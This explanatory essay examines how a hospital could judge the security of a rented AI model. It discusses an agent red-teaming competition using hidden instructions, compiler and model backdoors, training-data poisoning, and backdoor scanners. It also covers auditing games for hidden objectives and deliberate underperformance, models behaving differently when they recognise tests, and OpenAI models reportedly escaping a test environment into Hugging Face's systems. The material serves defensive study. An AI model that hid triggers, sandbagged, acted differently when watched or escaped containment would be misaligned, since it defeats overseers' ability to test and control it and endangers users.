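Attacks on a model's behaviour are much easier to repeat than break-ins, so researchers can collect far larger samples. In spring 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which contestants tried to make AI agents break their rules, for instance by disclosing private data. They could address an agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read. They made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 agents in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

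That is a success rate of about 3.3%. If every attempt had that chance independently of the others, someone who made 50 attempts would have about an 81% chance (1 − 0.967⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from their failures and reuse what works, so this figure is only a rough guide. Developers have also replaced the models of early 2025, so the competition is better evidence that persistence helps attackers than of how often today's agents would fail.

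Rescorla judged in July 2026 that filters and training work modestly well against misuse of hosted models, but that nobody knows how to defend robustly against hidden instructions. Both conclusions are qualitative, whereas a hospital would need to know how often attacks succeed against its own system, with its own letters and permissions, when attackers have time to adapt.

Tests also reveal little about a safeguard that someone has left switched off. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months. The Next Web reported the scale in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Customers have very little chance of finding a gap that the company running the filters missed for most of a year.

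### What general security certificates cover

The hospital's managers will probably never see a report on any of these tests. They are more likely to receive a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, which many companies request from anyone who handles their data.

In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant assesses a service company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The examination always covers security, and the company decides whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over several months. For example, the accountant might check whether the company closed the accounts of a sample of employees who left.

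ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages information security. The organisation chooses which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks, selects controls and explains why it has left out any that the standard lists. An accredited certifier checks that the organisation does this properly. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier normally returns each year during that time.

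Either examination could have exposed the careless supplier's shared password, if the supplier had included the relevant engineers and servers. Both are worth having because passwords and old accounts give attackers an easy way in. But neither requires anyone to test whether a model obeys instructions hidden in a letter, or specifies which attackers the defences must stop. A company that passes both could be anywhere above the lowest levels of RAND's scale, or possibly below them. ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, also focuses on how a company runs its processes. The hospital would learn more from the pages that define the scope and list the exceptions than from the logo on the supplier's website.

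### Are these just ordinary computer security problems?

Many security engineers would say that little of this is new. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026) describes AI models as "software systems at their core" and says many established security practices should keep working, with some changes. Stealing model weights is a form of file theft, and file theft, leaked chats, faulty components and excessive permissions all have long histories outside AI, as do their remedies.

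The objection doesn't weaken step 2, though it is right about a large part of the problem. Ordinary security fails regularly, even at organisations that spend heavily on it. RAND's examples include Google, Microsoft and several American intelligence agencies. At least one of the most capable models of its time had also leaked irreversibly by 2024. A known remedy helps only if the supplier has applied it, and the hospital can't see whether it has.

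Hidden instructions exploit a weakness similar to one that databases once had, in which text typed into a form could act as a command. Programmers learned to prevent this in databases by sending commands and data separately, but a language model has no equally reliable separation. Rescorla gives reasons to think that a robust defence may be impossible with current designs, and cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in support. The unpredictability of models also makes defence harder.

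Limiting an agent's permissions still reduces the damage that a hidden instruction can do. But the hospital's agent needs permission to write letters, and no restriction will stop it from leaving an allergy out of one.

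## What examining a model can and cannot show

The hospital's supplier could easily find out whether its engineers share a password, but it is less clear that anyone, including the developer, could tell whether the model contains hidden behaviour. If nobody can, some of the evidence that people lack, according to step 3, does not exist.

Computer scientists knew a version of this problem long before modern AI. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions that a computer runs. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described altering a compiler so that it secretly added a master password to the login program of the Unix operating system. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the change, so Thompson added a second one, which made the compiler insert both changes into any new compiler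 it translated. He then deleted both from the source code. The source code of the compiler and the login program now showed no sign of tampering, but every new copy of either program was still altered.

Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Tampering at a lower level, such as in the instructions built into a chip, would be even harder to find.

A note on an annotated copy of Thompson's lecture traces a countermeasure to a doctoral dissertation. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. A difference suggests tampering. The check misses tampering only if somebody has corrupted both compilers in the same way.

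It would be hard to verify an AI model by rebuilding it and comparing the result with the original. The closest thing a model has to source code is its training data and training software, so a checker would have to repeat the whole training run, which can cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Even then, two runs that start from different random numbers produce different weights, so a mismatch would not prove that anyone had tampered with the model.

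### Why weights are harder to read than source code

A reviewer of ordinary software can look for the part that checks passwords, because a programmer put it in one place and probably gave it a sensible name. Nobody wrote a language model's weights, and *The Story So Far*, an essay on attempts to understand these models, describes them as "grown, not built". What a model has learned about drug allergies may depend on thousands of weights, each of which also affects its answers on unrelated subjects, so a single weight means little by itself.

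A model's developer can see every weight and every activation (a number the model calculates while processing an input). It can run the same input a thousand times, change one number and see what happens. But *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) points out that activations are lists of raw numbers that a human reader cannot interpret directly. The introduction to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company publishes such research, makes a stronger claim about models: "nobody really knows how they work internally".

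The claim that nobody can fully inspect an AI model is more about limited understanding than limited access. Fully inspecting a model, in the sense that matters for security, would mean ruling out dangerous behaviour on every possible input, including inputs an attacker picks. Most ordinary software doesn't meet that standard either, but when somebody finds a flaw in a web browser, an engineer can usually rewrite the faulty lines. Engineers can't fix a flaw in a model this way.

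### What random testing can rule out

Anyone who can use a model can test it without understanding how it works. Suppose the hospital checks *n* randomly chosen discharge letters and finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, because any higher rate would probably have produced at least one error. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

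| Good letters in a row | The error rate could still be as high as | Bad letters this would mean in every 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1 |

The hospital would have to check about three million letters to show that fewer than one in a million has a serious error. A doctor who spent a minute on each would need 50,000 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work. Software could check faster, but it might overlook a missing allergy.

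The bound also assumes that the letters in the test resemble those in later use, and an attacker can make sure that they don't. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on a sample of ordinary applications and finds it accurate. But the company has secretly made the model approve any application with certain tiny alterations, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, and it sells the alterations to applicants. Hardly any application in the bank's sample would contain them by chance.

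Random testing is a poor way to find a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. If the trigger is a phrase of three words from a vocabulary of 100,000, an attacker who knows it needs one attempt, but a tester has to guess among 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possible phrases. Three million tests with random phrases would have about three chances in a billion of including the right one. Putting a thousand phrases into each test would improve this to about three in a million. Trying every phrase, at a thousand a second, would take about 32,000 years.

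### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Testers can choose inputs deliberately, and those with the weights can look for traces of tampering. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even these testers would miss some backdoors. Their theorems concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". A dishonest trainer keeps a secret key and delivers a classifier that seems normal. Anyone with the key can slightly alter any input to get the output they want.

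"Undetectable" means that no efficient method can expose the backdoor without the key. A method counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which excludes trying every possible key. The guarantee depends on the tester's access:

| | Black-box access | White-box access |
|---|---|---|
| What the tester has | Outputs for any inputs they choose | The classifier's full design and weights, and its training data |
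| What no efficient tester can do | Find a single input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ | Tell a backdoored classifier from an honest one much better than by guessing |
| Classifiers covered | Any | Two simple kinds, one of them a network with a single hidden layer |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems about lattices, or about patterns hidden in random data, are hard to solve |

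Cryptographers widely believe these assumptions, though nobody has proved them. With the black-box kind, even someone who has seen many altered inputs cannot produce a new one.

The theorems don't show that any model in use has such a backdoor. The white-box result, which is more alarming, does not cover the large networks behind today's language models. It also applies only if whoever trains the model is dishonest. A developer's customers might worry about that, but a developer that trusts its own staff and tools has less reason to.

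*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) goes further, showing how to plant backdoors in a large class of deep feedforward networks, which pass information through many layers in one direction. These backdoors are also better hidden, because the weights of honest and backdoored models follow almost the same statistical distribution. Even a tester with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess from the weights which kind of model they had. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, only the backdoor's holder can efficiently find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. The theorem doesn't automatically apply to language models, which have extra machinery for relating words to one another, but it weakens the hope that only very simple models can hide backdoors from testers with full access to the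 model.

### Backdoors planted by outsiders

Outsiders may also be able to plant backdoors by tampering with the training data that a developer collects from the public web. Researchers call this poisoning. Many assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack takes about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish when its input contained a trigger, while 100 were not. The largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, and the 250 documents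 made up 0.00016% of their training material. When the researchers instead poisoned a later stage of training, so that a trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than the percentage.

The backdoor in the study made models produce gibberish, which is harmless and easy to measure, and the largest model tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the most capable models have. In a related experiment, more training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. The study therefore supports the claim that a large training set gives little protection by itself more strongly than the claim that 250 documents would corrupt a leading commercial model. If they did, the developer would also be a victim and could tell its customers in good faith that it had planted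 nothing.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples cannot get the one-sided advantage that Goldwasser and colleagues described. Suppose an attacker teaches a model a trigger rule using 1,000 examples, some that fit the rule and some that don't. A defender with 1,000 examples of the same kind can run the same training and obtain a model that has learned the rule. If the rule is too complicated for the defender to learn from examples, it is also too complicated for the attacker to teach.

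Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret. With the easier rule, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together, but with the harder one neither did better than chance.

Examples of the trigger working are hard to get. Before the first attack, a defender has probably never seen one and may not suspect that a trigger exists. Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. It also doesn't apply to an insider who alters the weights directly or controls the random numbers used in training.

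### How well scanners find backdoors

Between 2020 and the mid-2020s, the American intelligence research agency IARPA paid several teams to build detectors for backdoors and tested the detectors on models that other teams had tampered with. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. One looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It is fast and works well on small models, especially when clean models are available for comparison, but in large models the oddities become too faint to notice. The other works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that would cause it. This takes much more computing, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

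Detectors that worked on images often failed on language, and nobody found a way to remove a backdoor and be confident that none of it remained. Some models had similar weaknesses that nobody had planted. For example, a model trained on pictures of cows only on grass may learn to detect the grass instead of the cow. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation.

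Scanners for language models have improved, at least against simple triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives results for a Microsoft scanner that works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and none of 13 clean models. Because only 13 clean models were tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, by the same reasoning as for the hospital's letters. The scanner has no formal guarantee and may miss triggers that depend on context.

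False alarms matter because poisoned models are probably rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 is poisoned, and a scanner catches 88% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, it would flag 88 of the 100 poisoned ones and 999 of the clean ones, so about 92% of its alarms would be false. A pass would be more useful, since only about one in 8,200 passing models would be poisoned. But an attacker with a copy of the scanner could keep adjusting a backdoor until the model passed, which would make the 88% detection rate nearly meaningless.

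Other tools only narrow the search. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model that repeated a hostile sentence whenever a prompt began with a certain marker about deployment. The method ranked phrases about deployment as the most likely triggers, but none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator would have known to look into deployment but would have had no proof that anything was wrong.

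### Looking for a hidden objective

Hidden behaviour can also be a general tendency with no particular trigger. In 2025 Anthropic held an auditing game in which teams with different access to a model looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in it. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training scored its answers, and further training had taught it to conceal this. According to the summary in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four teams found the objective. So people can sometimes discover what a model is hiding without knowing in advance what to look for. But these teams knew there was something to find, which real auditors do not, and four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps. In another 2025 game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

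*AuditBench* makes such games repeatable by using an AI agent as the investigator. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring one country's interests, and not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right.

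The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, which needs no access to the weights, raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied pieces of text for the suspect model to continue. Tools that examined the models' internal activity helped with some of the easier models but did worse overall than the best black-box tools. Part of the problem was the agent itself, which sometimes ignored a good tool, followed false leads, or drew the wrong conclusion from the right clue.

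The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a stronger investigator might do considerably better. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that behaviour trained into a model this narrowly may be easier to find than problems that arise on their own. On the models trained most thoroughly to conceal their behaviour, the agent's success rate averaged 22.2%, and no tool raised it more than 2.1 percentage points above the rate for plain conversation.

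One hidden behaviour, which would have been especially awkward in a real audit, was that the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools for examining internal activity helped find it. The most effective approach was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which showed the agent where to look.

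### Models that behave differently when tested

Researchers deliberately built in that behaviour, but models from leading developers also respond to signs that they are being tested. During a test in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to its evaluators with "I think you're testing me" (Fortune, 2025). *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that this recognition affected Anthropic's existing tests for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour contrary to what the developer intended. Sonnet 4.5 scored an unexpectedly perfect 0% on these tests, but when researchers partly suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

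A test like this one measures how a model behaves when it detects a test. Security tests could have the same problem, including a test of whether the hospital's agent would leak a record. A 3/*n* bound calculated from a million clean results would not apply on the ward if the agent behaved differently there.

Making tests more realistic may not be enough, because the tester's identity can matter too. *User awareness in frontier models*, an August 2026 study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues with Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, examined how models respond to different users. It gave Claude models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. The 280 identities ranged from ordinary Americans to athletes and well-known AI researchers. When the user appeared to be a famous AI researcher, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said,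 and it gave slightly lower marks when grading answers.

Those averages are small, but some individuals had much larger effects. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, that confidence fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious. The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several developers, and reported confidence was lower for Askell on 22 of them. Nothing suggests that the developers intended this, and Zhong and colleagues did not find it obviously harmful. But a well-known safety researcher who tests a model may get different results from a hospital clerk.

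Models used to give more of this away. Many of them write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned recognising the user in 30% of the reasoning that Zhong and colleagues examined. For the latest GPT and Claude models the figure was below 3%, although their behaviour still changed. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

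In the same article, the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited about 30 AI companies, proposed sampling what models do when nothing indicates that they are being observed. Steinhardt objected that such samples reveal problems only after they have occurred. Both points seem right. A sample of real use avoids artificial tests, but it cannot include an attack that nobody has tried yet.

### What interpretability tools can do

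Interpretability is the study of what happens inside models. Its most ambitious researchers hoped to break a model down into understandable parts and explain how those parts produce its behaviour. A complete explanation would come close to a full inspection of the model.

Two of the leading groups have moved away from that goal. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now prioritizes work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating its internal activity into ordinary language has been easier, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this as the basis for some of its monitors.

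Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one of these translators from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to recreate the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recreated activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about it. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was treating a situation as a test, although its output did not mention this.

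The model's own words no longer reliably provide this kind of evidence. But training doesn't directly reward a description for being true or easy to understand, and a plausible description could be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. Lindsey's team does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

Developers may soon need interpretability tools more than they do now. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Britain's AI Security Institute likewise warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. Better interpretability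 tools might make up for this, but nobody yet knows whether they will improve fast enough.

### Could partial tools and a controlled build be enough?

Many engineers would reply that full inspection is the wrong standard. Regulators can't test every tablet of a medicine, because the test destroys the tablet, so they also inspect the factory. A developer could similarly record where its training data came from, restrict who can change the training software, and then use imperfect tools to look for any problems that got through. Reese and colleagues recommend much the same combination, along with filters and monitoring while the model is in use. Even Thompson begins his lecture by suggesting that trusting the people who wrote the software may matter more than inspecting it.

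Checks on a model work best against crude attacks. A tampered model has to pass every check, and the attacker may not know all of them. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that audits before release can catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. A developer that finds such a model can discard it without understanding how it works. If the developer misses one, restrictions on what an agent may do limit the damage.

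Adding more tools helps less than one might expect, because an extra tool is useful only if it works on models where the others fail. In *AuditBench*, when one tool failed on a model, the others usually failed too. A capable attacker would try to build such a model.

Control over the build also has gaps. A developer can supervise its engineers, but it can't read every page it collects from the web, and experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that a few hundred bad documents could be enough to plant a backdoor. Proving that training followed the agreed procedure would help more against a dishonest trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof would have to cover the random numbers as well as the data, and that producing it would take considerably more work than the training itself. The proof would suit a customer who specifies the procedure and pays someone else to carry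 it out, but the hospital is paying for the developer's expertise and wouldn't know what procedure to ask for.

For now, nobody can fully inspect a large language model, so nobody can rule out every hidden behaviour in one. But a developer that controls its training carefully, scans the result and has skilled people search it can make many kinds of tampering unlikely, and can know much more about its model than a developer that does none of this. The hospital can do very little of this itself because it rents the model over the internet and has no weights to scan or training records to read. It would also need separate proof that the model answering its requests is the one the developer examined.

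## What developers disclose

The hospital can examine very little of the system it relies on, so it depends on what better-informed people choose to disclose. The value of a disclosure depends on who receives it, what it covers and whether the recipient can check it.

| Disclosure | From whom to whom | What it can reveal about security | Whether the recipient can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Developer to everyone | The protections the developer intends to have | Hardly ever |
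| System card | Developer to everyone, usually when it releases a model | How one model did in tests | Only where outsiders can repeat the tests |
| Confidential filing | Developer to a regulator | Risks and weaknesses too sensitive to publish | Yes, if the regulator has the staff and legal power to investigate |
| Employee's warning | Employee to managers, directors, a regulator or a journalist | What happens in practice | Directors and regulators can demand records, but newspaper readers cannot |

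### Promises and test results

By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on severe risks from their models, according to METR. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes their contents as measures developers "intend to implement". A policy is therefore mainly evidence of what a company planned at the time of publication.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models came close to danger thresholds.

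Even when a policy stays the same, outsiders may not know enough to apply it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading of OpenAI's published framework, the models had reached its highest danger level. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about this, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

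A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model and what it found. The card for OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, described a simulated test of a monitor for dangerous questions about biology. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* records that the monitor caught 98.7% of cases and missed four. That implies about 308 cases (4 ÷ 0.013), so the true miss rate on similar cases could be as high as about 3%. These figures are far more informative than a promise of strong safeguards. But OpenAI had not published the code and prompts for all of its risk tests, so readers could not check the results by repeating the tests.

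Developers also decide whether and when to publish such documents. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclosed about their leading models, giving one point for each of 100 kinds of information made public. Two researchers scored every item independently, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then contest the results. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before.

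The average score fell partly because the indicators and the group of companies changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several of the others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and those four averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, and the fall would have been about half as large.

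Some companies, though, disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

Four indicators bear most directly on security. One covers whether a company discloses how it prevents the theft of its model's weights. The other three cover whether it discloses major security incidents, explains how outsiders can report flaws, and states its policy on legal action against researchers who test its models in good faith (a "safe harbour"). These three belong to a group of seven indicators on what happens after release, which also covers rewards for finding flaws, misuse incidents, coordination with governments and user feedback.

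| Company | Overall score (of 100) | Discloses measures against theft of weights | After-release indicators met (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Yes | 7 |
| Writer | 72 | Yes | 6 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Yes | 5 |
| Anthropic | 46 | Yes | 4 |
| Google | 41 | Yes | 3 |
| Amazon | 39 | Yes | 4 |
| OpenAI | 35 | Yes | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | No | 0 |
| Meta | 31 | No | 2 |
| Alibaba | 26 | No | 0 |
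| Mistral | 18 | Yes | 3 |
| Midjourney | 14 | No | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | No | 0 |

The theft column follows from each company's score on a group of five indicators about safeguards. IBM met all seven after-release indicators, so it earned the points for incidents, flaw reports and safe harbour. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI earned none of the three. Readers cannot tell from the totals which points the companies in between earned.

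The point for theft prevention is easy to get. A company can earn it by describing specific steps or by stating that it takes none. OpenAI earned it with a blog post. The sample answer for this indicator mentions encrypted storage and monthly audits of staff access, but a company could copy that answer without doing the audits and still get the point. IBM also earned it, although it releases the weights of its leading model for free and so has little reason to worry about theft. The index measures openness, so a company with poor security could in principle score 100.

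Even so, asking companies for this information seems to have had some effect. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had made security promises to the White House. By the end of 2024, 11 had published no evidence that they were keeping their promise to protect model weights. The index found more disclosure, partly because some companies released new information in response to it.

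Paying customers may also have some influence. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, and so demands more information. That is encouraging for the hospital, but if it wants one of the most capable models, it will probably deal with Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which scored between 35 and 46.

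### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised copying or changes. If the company makes an important change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It must also publish a report with each new model.

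The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI depends more on confidential filings. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the code or in another way. By December 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed in full and xAI had signed in part. The other five, including Meta and DeepSeek, had not signed. Wan and colleagues note that the Act requires little public disclosure from developers.

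| | California's SB 53 | The EU's code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | For the security rules, the most capable models, usually those trained with more than 10²⁵ |
| Information about security | How the company protects unreleased weights | Which attackers the defences should stop, and how |
| What the public sees | The framework and model reports, with redactions | Summaries, where these help others to assess or reduce risks |
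| What the company may leave out | Details that would endanger trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Sensitive business details, and details that would weaken the safeguards |
| Who checks | The state's attorney general, who can sue | The EU's AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

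A company that redacts information under SB 53 must describe what kind it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Companies also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but the public does not see these summaries. After the Hugging Face breach, former OpenAI director Helen Toner called for greater visibility into how companies use their own AI internally, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details about how the Hugging Face hack happened* (2026).

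New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is much like California's law, SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has also inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

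The reasoning behind these laws is that governments may entrench bad rules if they regulate AI too early, but may leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them. It also gives officials powers to verify the companies' claims, and the resulting evidence should help legislators write better laws later. Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify".

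A year after the law passed, California relied more on trusting developers than on verifying what they disclosed. Singer and colleagues list basic choices the state still faces, including which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The state also needs a stronger system for evaluating models and has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

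Companies also write the standards they have to meet. A vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one, and a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes its reasons. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the law's main duties.

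The law's scope is the most important limit for the hospital. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A leak of one hospital's records would normally fall far below these thresholds. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 without publishing anything about how it protects those records, although privacy laws may impose separate duties.

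### Warnings from employees

Employees may know that a company's practice differs from its policy. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with directors every quarter.

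These protections apply to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a shared password might not qualify, and the password might not pose a serious enough danger to be covered. Other employment laws could still protect that engineer, but people may not want to risk their careers on a legal technicality.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) found that OpenAI was the only company that had published its whistleblowing policy. More is also known about employees' security warnings at OpenAI than at any other company, and accounts of those warnings suggest that a published policy does little to make managers act.

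In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of how its technology worked. According to Tech.co's *Why Did OpenAI Keep Its 2023 Hack Secret From The Public?*, executives told the staff but not the public because they did not consider the theft a threat to national security. The *New York Times* revealed it more than a year later. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, sent the directors a memo calling for better protection against foreign theft. CryptoSlate reported that OpenAI disputed his description of its security and said it had dealt with the breach and told the board before he joined.

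Five people told Reuters that employees had been warning OpenAI's leaders and directors about lax security since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees concluded that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security.

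In September 2026, the *New York Times* reported another warning, quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). Months before the breach, two employees wrote to top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed.

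OpenAI says that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate, tightly restricted stores, and that the shared store doesn't contain model weights. In August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of the people who spoke to Reuters.

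Accounts like these need some caution because the sources are anonymous, dissatisfied employees are more likely to talk to reporters, and after any disaster it is easy to find somebody who predicted it. But the complaint about the code store is specific, and OpenAI disputes how much the store contains, not whether it exists. OpenAI's own technical report on the Hugging Face breach also describes warning signs that the company missed or did not act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

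OpenAI's competitors have had fewer employees speak to the press, but that doesn't show that they are more secure. Their staff may have less to complain about, or they may be more loyal or more afraid, and the hospital can't tell which.

### The objection that disclosure helps attackers

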